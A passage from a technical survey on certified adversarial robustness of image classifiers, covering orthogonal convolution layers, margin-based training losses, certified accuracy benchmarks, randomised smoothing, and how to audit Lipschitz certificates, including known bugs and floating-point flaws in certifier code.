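R and M have to stay orthogonal during training. The other orthogonal layers compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step, but LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly. It turns the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of Δ. Because Δ is small, a short series approximates the exponential well enough, and an update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications.

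For the smallest updates, where the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt truncates the series to I + Δ + Δ²/2. The truncated series never shortens a vector but can lengthen one by up to two parts in ten million. These errors add up, so after each epoch LipNeXt computes an SVD of every matrix and resets all the singular values to one.

The algorithm as printed leaves out the step that makes Δ skew-symmetric, although the paper's formula for the basic update includes it. The algorithm divides a running average of the gradients by another running average, entry by entry, and the resulting matrix need not be skew-symmetric. Without the missing step, the exponential would not be orthogonal.

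Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts directly on a k × k kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. They consider it an open question whether one exists.

### What the layers cost

Prach and colleagues compared seven constructions in the same convolutional architecture, with 1.5 to 100 million parameters, on one A100 GPU. The table gives the leading terms of their estimates for c channels, k × k windows, n × n positions and t inner iterations. The middle column counts the multiplications each training step performs on the weights, ignoring constant factors.

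| Layer | Work on the weights | Work per input after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolution | none | 1 convolution |
| AOL | c³k⁴ | 1 convolution |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | 1 convolution |
| CPL | n²c²k² | 2 convolutions |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | 2 convolutions |
| SOC | c²k²t | 12 convolutions |
| Cayley | n²c³ | Fourier transforms and n²c² |
| LOT | 4n²c³t | Fourier transforms and n²c² |

For 64 channels, 3 × 3 windows and 32 × 32 positions, the work on the weights takes about 21 million multiplications for AOL, 270 million for Cayley and 11 billion for LOT with ten iterations. An ordinary convolution of a batch of 128 images takes about 5 billion. The work on the weights does not grow with the batch size, so it is a smaller share of the total for larger batches. Doubling the number of channels multiplies this work by eight in most of the constructions, but the work of the convolution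 only by four.

In the measurements, CPL trained only slightly more slowly than an ordinary network, and SOC took about three times as long per epoch. AOL and SLL trained at close to ordinary speed in small models but were slower in large ones. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer, and the largest LOT model did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as an ordinary network. Cayley was about twice as fast as LOT because its code used real-valued instead of complex Fourier transforms.

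These measurements apply to the code of the time, and newer versions have changed the order. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), the default convolution in *Orthogonium*, builds on BCOP. Boissin and colleagues report that AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution with batches of 256 images from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes.

AOC also handles strides by combining a BCOP kernel with a strided kernel whose windows don't overlap. The strided kernel is orthogonal if the rows of its K are orthonormal. For example, a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel followed by a 2 × 2 kernel with stride two merges into one 3 × 3 kernel with stride two. Merging the same kind of kernel with SLL gives residual blocks that can change the image size and the number of channels.

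*Orthogonium* includes other parts that a 1-Lipschitz network needs. Its replacement for batch normalisation subtracts a running mean but does not divide by a standard deviation. One of its residual blocks applies a layer to half the channels and passes the other half through unchanged. If the layer preserves the gradient's length, so does the block, whereas a convex combination of two branches can shorten the gradient.

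Testing the library also uncovered an error in published code. An activation based on Householder reflections was missing a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of one. In a network with ten such activations, a bound calculated with a constant of one for each could be too small by a factor of up to 32. Even correct layers have norms of one only within a tolerance, and for some methods the tests accept singular values up to 0.005 away from one.

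LipNeXt was designed for much larger networks. On eight H100 graphics processors, Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter version at 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. Part of the difference comes from LipNeXt's use of 16-bit numbers in training.

### Choosing a construction

If prediction speed matters most, AOC and AOL are good choices because the finished layer is an ordinary convolution with a stored kernel. AOC also supports strides, groups of channels and changes in the number of channels, which makes it the easiest to fit into an existing convolutional architecture. AOL is simpler and its guarantee covers zero padding on images of any size, but its layers may shorten the vectors that pass through them.

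When training time or memory is scarce, CPL is a reasonable choice if two convolutions per layer are acceptable. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, but suggested SOC for those with ample computing power because it was sometimes slightly more accurate. SLL needs more resources to train than CPL when there are many channels, but its bound doesn't depend on power iteration converging.

The Cayley transform and BRO suit small images and layers that need filters as wide as the image. On large images, the Fourier transforms and the separate matrix for every frequency require a lot of computation. LipNeXt uses only matrix products and shifts, which is an advantage for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, if the designer is willing to give up learned spatial filters.

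## Training for large margins, and the accuracy that has been certified

A network built entirely from layers of norm one has a valid Lipschitz bound of L = 1 before training begins, but with random weights its scores for different classes may be almost equal. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give a certified radius of 0.01/1.414 = 0.007, which is valid but too small to be useful. The layers only fix the divisor in the certificate, so training has to enlarge the margin between the scores.

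Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

The distance between images also limits their margins. If a network assigns two images to different classes, their certified regions cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two labels, so the two radii add up to at most the distance between the images. An ordinary network can lower its training loss by scaling up all its scores, but a network with L fixed at one cannot, so the loss function influences which images get larger margins.

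### Hinge loss and cross-entropy with an offset

To certify a radius ε, an image needs a margin of √2·L·ε. For ε = 36/255 (about 0.141) and L = 1, this is 0.2. Let M be the true class's score minus the highest other score, so M is negative if the prediction is wrong. The hinge loss is the amount by which M falls short:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

It drops to zero as soon as the network certifies the image at radius ε, so training gains nothing by widening that margin further.

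A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. Written out, with y as the true class, the loss is

t · ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^((F_j − F_y + m)/t)).

Only differences between scores matter here, so subtracting m from the true class's score has the same effect as adding m to every other class's score, which is what Lipschitz-margin training does. Brau and colleagues give m = √2·L·ε as a typical choice.

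Suppose L = 1 and the first of three classes is correct:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| After subtracting 0.2 from the correct class | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The prediction is correct, but the margin of 0.15 certifies a radius of only 0.106. After the subtraction, class 2 has the highest score, so the loss is computed as if the image were misclassified. At t = 1, the offset raises the loss from 0.79 to 0.90. As t tends to zero, the loss with the offset approaches the hinge loss, and at t = 0.01 both are 0.05.

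The temperature t determines how much training still rewards margin beyond the required 0.2. With two classes and an offset of 0.2, the loss for an image at a margin of exactly 0.2 falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of margin at every temperature. At a margin of 1, the rate is 0.31 for t = 1 but only 0.04 for t = 1/4. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on images near the threshold. A higher one continues to reward large margins, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but, as Brau and colleagues note, lowers clean accuracy.

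### EMMA adapts the offset to each class

With many classes, the closest competitor to the correct class changes often during training. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, tracked the class with the second-highest score for each training image. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with only about 10% on CIFAR-10. GloRo's extra class pushes down the score of one competitor at a time, so progress against one class can be lost while the network is trained against another.

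Their loss, efficient margin maximisation (EMMA), raises the scores of all incorrect classes at once. For each incorrect class i, it computes the radius the network currently certifies against that class:

κ_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_i,

where K_i bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. It limits κ_i to the range from 0 to ε, multiplies the result by K_i and adds it to F_i. Ordinary cross-entropy follows.

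In the example above, with K_i = √2, the radius against class 2 is 0.106, so EMMA adds 0.15 to the score of class 2, which then ties with the correct class at 0.90. The radius against class 3 is 0.78, which exceeds the limit of 0.141, so class 3 gets the full 0.2 and its score rises to zero. If an incorrect class already scores higher than the true one, EMMA adds nothing to it. The network therefore has to classify the image correctly first, and the required radius then grows with the radius it has achieved. Training treats the limited radius as a constant but includes the gradient of K_i, so it can reduce the loss by lowering the Lipschitz bound as well as by widening the margin.

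Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as requiring the large radius against the nearby competitor rather than uniformly against all classes. The offset does vary in size between classes, but the loss sums over every class, which is why EMMA was introduced.

### Logit annealing moves effort away from safe images

Earlier work on orthogonal networks used certificate regularisation, which subtracts a multiple γ of the margin from the cross-entropy loss whenever the prediction is correct. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that this reward switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified, and that its gradient grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true class approaches one. The gradient with respect to the probability does grow this way, but the gradient with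 respect to the margin always has size γ. The problem is therefore that the reward pushes to increase a very large margin as strongly as it pushes to increase one just above zero.

BRONet's logit annealing loss reduces this pull towards a larger margin. It computes the true class's probability p using an offset and temperature as above, then multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β. The defaults are an offset of 2, a temperature of 0.75 and β = 5. The table shows the pull for two classes, calculated from the formula.

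| Margin | Offset and temperature only | With logit annealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

When L = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, a tenth of the offset of 2. Without annealing, an image with a margin of 2 would have more than half the influence of one with a margin of 0.2. Annealing reduces that fraction to about a twentieth.

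On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with logit annealing than with certificate regularisation, as one would expect if training moved margin from safe images to others. In a small ten-layer network for CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

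### Certified accuracy on four datasets

The table compares three families of networks trained without generated images. LiResNet (Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses residual blocks of the form x + convolution(x), with no activation inside the block, so each block is equivalent to a single convolution whose norm can be measured directly instead of bounded by 1 + L. Lai and colleagues reran LiResNet for comparison with BRONet. The LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues' January 2026 paper and appear to be the highest published for deterministic l2 certificates. All accuracies are in per cent.

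| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 83 million | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
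| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 133 million | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
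| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98 million | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

BRONet and LiResNet score almost the same on the CIFAR datasets. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost half a percentage point, so a lead of 0.8 points is weak evidence that one model is better. Lai and colleagues averaged three runs for their main results, which reduces the variation from training but not from the choice of test images.

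Lai and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet comparison is less certain than it appears in their table. The original LiResNet paper reports 33.6% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, well above both the 26.2% they got when they reran LiResNet and BRONet's 29.0%. They excluded generated images from their rerun, and other settings may also have differed.

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for ImageNet at radius 1, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points compared with the model trained for 36/255. LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1, but it had only 51 million parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of LipNeXt's design.

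The highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated data is still 49.0%, from an older AOL network with 136 million parameters, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. A large SLL network has similar results, with 47.1% certified accuracy and 73.3% clean accuracy. When Lai and colleagues later trained SLL layers and six other layer types with the same recipe, SLL's accuracy fell with radius about as steeply as the others'. SLL's earlier advantage at large radii may therefore have come from the training recipe rather than the layer.

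### Layer type matters less than the recipe

In that experiment, Lai and colleagues put seven types of convolution into the LiResNet architecture and trained each version with logit annealing and 4 million generated images. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Layer | Convolution layers in the main part | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
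| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| Norm limited only by the loss | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |

At radius 36/255, certified accuracy differs by 1.9 points between the best and worst layers. This gap may overstate the effect of the layer type, because memory limits forced LOT, Cayley and Cholesky to use fewer layers. Among BRO, SOC and the ordinary convolutions with norms limited only by the loss, the difference is 0.2 points, or about 20 test images. The Cayley network from the original 2021 paper reached 61.4%, so the newer architecture, loss and data together added 16 points with the same method of keeping the convolution orthogonal.

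An ImageNet experiment by the same group separates some of these effects. LiResNet began with a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 36/255. The new loss raised this to 36.6%, replacing a learned downsampling layer with length-preserving pooling then raised it to 37.1%, and adding BRO layers brought it to 37.6%. Lai and colleagues added the changes in only one order, and each gain might differ in another.

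Larger networks help most when there is enough data. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the parameter count by about 16, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 blocks at a width of 2,048 raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but doubling the depth to 128 blocks brought no further gain. At a fixed size of a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

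On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt in the main table has a certified accuracy two points higher than the smaller one at 36/255, but 2.6 points lower at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the network achieves large margins on the training images but not on new ones.

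### Generated images and the amount of data

Training on images generated by diffusion models reduces this overfitting. In 2023, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* reported a gain from 36.4% to 38.9% for a GloRo network on CIFAR-100. More recent networks gain more. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Without generated images | With generated images |
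| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 44.1 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Lai and colleagues trained BRONet with 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets they also increased the batch size from 256 to 1,024 and removed weight decay, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. On ImageNet, BRONet with generated images reaches 40.7% certified accuracy, slightly more than the 40.3% LipNeXt reaches without them, although LipNeXt has a billion parameters and is more than ten times as large.

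With generated images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 63.6% clean accuracy, and 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% certified accuracy at the three radii. Its accuracy falls almost twice as much between 36/255 and 72/255 as between zero and 36/255, whereas other networks in the same comparison lose accuracy much more evenly. The 55.2% figure may be correct, but it would be worth repeating the run before relying on it.

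*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers an explanation for why data matters. It constructs a classification problem in which each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one very small coordinate. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, and the sign of the small coordinate equals the label. A linear classifier that reads only the small coordinate is always right, but a tiny perturbation can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead, one pattern at a time.

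With 1,000 training examples, their construction uses 16 large coordinates, which can form 65,536 patterns. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and a robust classifier can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.8% on average, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real photographs are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert find a similar effect. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, and could still train accurate classifiers on them. A robust network cannot use such faint features. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robust accuracy. They also report that robust architectures can fit the training images with large margins, which is evidence against Lai and colleagues' view that limited capacity is the main obstacle, at least for networks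 and datasets of this size.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at 5 points each would raise accuracy by over 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7 points. Either generated images help much less than the same number of real photographs, or the trend flattens well before 4 million images.

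### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, usually adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. If the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under this noise, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, the radius is 0.42. Brau and colleagues point out that this too is a Lipschitz certificate. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each class probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever network casts the votes. Smoothing can therefore certify a network without knowing the norms of its layers.

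The exact probabilities are unknown, so the method has to estimate them from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, this shows only that p₁ is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises to 0.95.

Hu and colleagues argue in the LipNeXt paper that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That depends on the application, and users can lower the error rate by taking more samples. The computation needed for sampling is harder to avoid, and it has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer, while Lipschitz methods certify whole test sets.

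It is less clear which approach certifies more images. Even without generated data, LipNeXt now exceeds the 64.2% that smoothing reached on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 GloRo comparison, but smoothing has improved since. In 2023, the LiResNet paper still credited smoothing with the best certified performance, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names both approaches as the state of the art for l2 perturbations. The LipNeXt paper tests ImageNet at radius 1 because smoothing papers commonly use that radius, but it includes no smoothing results there.

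### Accuracy under attack

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, but it provides no certificate. As in the GloRo results, the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Lai and colleagues measured both for a 37-million-parameter BRONet, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, for the second. The network's clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the other results in per cent.

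| Radius | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, certified | CIFAR-100, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, certified | Tiny-ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 12.3 | 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy grows from 6 points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. Much of the decline in certified accuracy at larger radii may therefore reflect loose certificates rather than successful attacks. BRONet resists the attacks this well without adversarial training.

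Brau and colleagues cite 74% accuracy under attack for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on 300 million generated images. The gap between this and LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 73.2% doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a certificate. They give neither the norm nor the size of the perturbation, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit.

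### What an l2 radius leaves out

A faint change can exceed the usual certified l2 radius of 36/255 if it affects every pixel. Brightening a whole CIFAR image by one grey level is a perturbation of l2 size √3,072/255, or about 55/255. Moving the image sideways by one pixel usually changes it far more, although a person would hardly notice.

An l2 certificate also gives weak guarantees against attacks that may change every value by up to a fixed amount. If the limit is 2/255 per value, the perturbation's l2 norm can reach 111/255 on CIFAR-10. BRONet certifies 42.5% of test images at the smaller radius of 108/255, so its l2 certificates cover at most 42.5% of images against such attacks. STAPS, a method designed for this kind of perturbation, certifies 62.7%. BRONet's accuracy under an attack of this size was 68.8%, so it may be much more robust than its certificates guarantee.

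The same l2 radius also allows a smaller change per value on larger images. Spread evenly over all values, a perturbation of 36/255 is 0.65 of a grey level on a CIFAR image, but only 0.09 on an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. A radius of 1 on ImageNet is 0.66 of a grey level, almost the same as 36/255 on CIFAR. By this measure, LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 should be compared with 22.4% on ImageNet rather than 41.2%.

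## How to check a claimed certificate

The certified accuracies in the previous section are only as reliable as the bounds on L behind them. Anyone who has a network's weights and code can check such a bound in five steps:

1. Find out whether the developer bounded the norm of J or only that of K.
2. List every operation between the image file and the scores, and check that the bound includes a factor for each.
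3. Check that each factor is an upper bound and not an unfinished estimate.
4. Check whether rounding errors could invalidate the result.
5. Check that the radius and the pixel values use the same scale.

### An audit of one claim

Suppose a classifier has six 3 × 3 convolution layers with stride one, ReLUs between them and a final layer with norm one. Spectral normalisation has scaled every filter matrix K to norm one. The margin for one image is 2. The developer sets L = 1 and claims a certified radius of 2/1.414 = 1.414.

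The size of the vector that power iteration stores shows which matrix the developer normalised. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, power iteration on the filter matrix K stores an output vector of 64 entries, while power iteration on the Jacobian J stores one of 65,536. Here the stored vectors have 64 entries, so the developer normalised K, and the auditor has to measure the norm of J separately. That norm is 1.8 for each layer, so the six layers together can stretch a perturbation by up to 1.8⁶ = 34.0.

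The preprocessing code also divides every pixel value by a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes any perturbation four times as large before it reaches the first layer.

| What the bound includes | Bound on L | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter norms only, as claimed | 1 | 1.414 |
| Jacobian norms | 34.0 | 0.0416 |
| Jacobian norms and preprocessing | 136 | 0.0104 |

The claimed radius is 136 times larger than the radius of 0.0104 that the bound supports. The smaller radius is still a valid certificate, but it equals only 2.65 grey levels, which covers a change of one level in each of seven pixel values. The usual test radius of 36/255 is almost 14 times larger.

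This result holds only if 1.8 is an upper bound on each norm, and power iteration does not guarantee that, as Delattre and colleagues point out. If the auditor stopped the iteration too early and the true norms were 1.85, the bound on L would be 160 and the radius 0.0088. If the auditor had not measured J at all, the general limit of three per layer would give a bound of 2,916 on L and a radius of about 0.0005.

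The radius of 0.0416 in the second row is correct for the normalised image, whose values are four times as far apart as the original's. Multiplying it by 0.25 gives 0.0104 on the original scale from 0 to 1. A developer who compared 0.0416 with other networks' results at 36/255 would overstate the robustness fourfold. Including the factor of four in L and then converting the radius as well gives 0.0026, which is valid but needlessly small.

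### Operations that are easy to miss

The list of operations should come from the program that runs, because diagrams often omit preprocessing and normalisation. If each of the six layers in the example also added its input to its output, its factor would be 2.8 instead of 1.8. The bound on L would rise to about 1,930, and the radius would fall to 0.0007.

Subtracting a mean during preprocessing has no effect on distances, but dividing the colour channels by different standard deviations can multiply the l2 size of a perturbation by up to one over the smallest of them. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block multiplies that size by seven. A step that rounds its values, such as JPEG compression, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the certificate can only cover perturbations added after it.

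For batch normalisation, the auditor needs the averages that the network stored during training. If the layer uses the statistics of the current batch, an image's scores depend on the other images in the batch, so a certificate for that image alone is meaningless. A layer whose largest channel factor is 5 would reduce the radius in the example from 0.0104 to 0.0021.

Multiplying in a separate factor for batch normalisation often gives too pessimistic a bound when it directly follows a convolution. For example, suppose a 1 × 1 convolution doubles one channel and halves another, and batch normalisation then multiplies the same channels by 0.5 and 2. The product of the two norms is 4, but the two steps together leave the input unchanged, so their joint norm is 1. To get the tighter bound, the auditor multiplies each output channel's weights by its batch normalisation factor and measures the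 norm of the merged layer. A ReLU between the two steps would prevent this merging.

Layer normalisation is harder to bound because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. As Brau and colleagues note, the layer's amplification grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, often 10⁻⁵, which caps the amplification at about 316 times the learned scale. The cap is a valid factor in the network's bound, but one such layer would make most certificates useless.

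### Three faults in GloRo's code

A program can issue false certificates even when the formula it implements is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three ways to make the reference implementation of Leino and colleagues' GloRo method certify predictions that are not robust.

The first fault is in power iteration, which should rescale its vector to length one at every pass. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. This makes almost no difference for ordinary weights, but in a layer whose only weight is 0.00001, each pass multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, and the rescaling brings its length back only to 0.09. Further passes shrink it again, and the code returns a norm of 0.0000094, about 6% too low.

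Tobler and colleagues showed that the error can be much larger. They trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. In a ReLU network, this changes neither the predictions nor the true robustness. If the second-to-last layer starts with norm one, the added 10⁻⁹ matters after only about 15 halvings. The code eventually computed Lipschitz constants so small that it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58.

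Within that radius, Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images that the code had certified. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can therefore be robust at 1.58. (Brau and colleagues describe the share of adversarial examples as greater than 98.42%, but 8,682 images are 86.8% of the test set.)

The second fault is in how the code handles ties. To decide whether a prediction is safe, the code compares the highest score with the scores the other classes could reach. It should exclude only the predicted class from this comparison, but it excludes every class that shares the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no class is left to compare against, and the code certifies the prediction at every radius even though the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did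 for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

The third comes from the limits of 32-bit numbers. For a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸, the code rounds the Lipschitz constant to zero and certifies everything.

These faults occur only with unusual weights or inputs, so they give little reason to doubt GloRo's published accuracies. On three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with GloRo in the usual way, the certified robust accuracy from the original code was at most 0.22 percentage points above their own verified result. They consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for issuing certificates.

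### What the verified program proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The program first computes an upper bound on each layer's norm by Gram iteration. It uses exact fractions, shortens them to 16 decimal places after each step to keep them manageable, and adds the resulting error to the bound. Its method for computing square roots never underestimates them.

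The program then takes a vector of scores and a radius. If it returns "certified", the proof guarantees that every input within that radius of the original has the same predicted class. This rules out all three faults, including mistakes in handling ties. The proof assumes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that a matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm.

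The specification describes a network as a list of weight matrices with ReLUs between them, and leaves out biases, convolutions, residual sums and normalisation layers. It also leaves out preprocessing, so the guaranteed radius is measured on the scale of the inputs to the first matrix. The program does not check whether the predicted class is correct. The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks round after almost every operation.

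Computing the norms with exact fractions took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Rounding can affect both the calculation of the radius and the network's scores. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) studies the first problem. In one MNIST example the error in the radius appeared only in the 13th decimal place, but any overestimate makes a guarantee false. The paper recommends interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value. The lower end of the range for the radius is then safe to report.

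Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies the second problem by testing whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough that rounding doesn't matter. Murray looked for errors in the verified certifier's own certificates by using an attack to cross the decision boundary, then moving back towards the original image and requesting certificates very close to the boundary. For each of the three networks, this search found 30 pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the certificate ruled this out.

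The radii of these false certificates were tiny in 32-bit floating point (float32), between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit floating point (float16), they reached about 0.009. A separate search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for these networks at the usual test radii.

Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every output of the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the next layer's biases to cancel it. With exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125. The changed network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. Similar changes to the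 CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates at radius 0.141.

A larger value of L would not solve this, because rounding makes the output jump, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Each layer stretches the error from earlier layers by at most about its own norm, then adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. Following these errors to the scores gives two allowances, E₁ for the original image and E₂ for any perturbed image within the radius ε. The prediction is certified if

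margin > √2 · L · ε + E₁ + E₂,

provided that no number in the network grows too large for its format, which the method also checks. In the audit above, allowances of 0.01 each would reduce the radius from 0.0104 to 0.0103.

The table compares the certified robust accuracy, in per cent, of the same three networks. The last column uses a second run of each network in float64, a 64-bit format, to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

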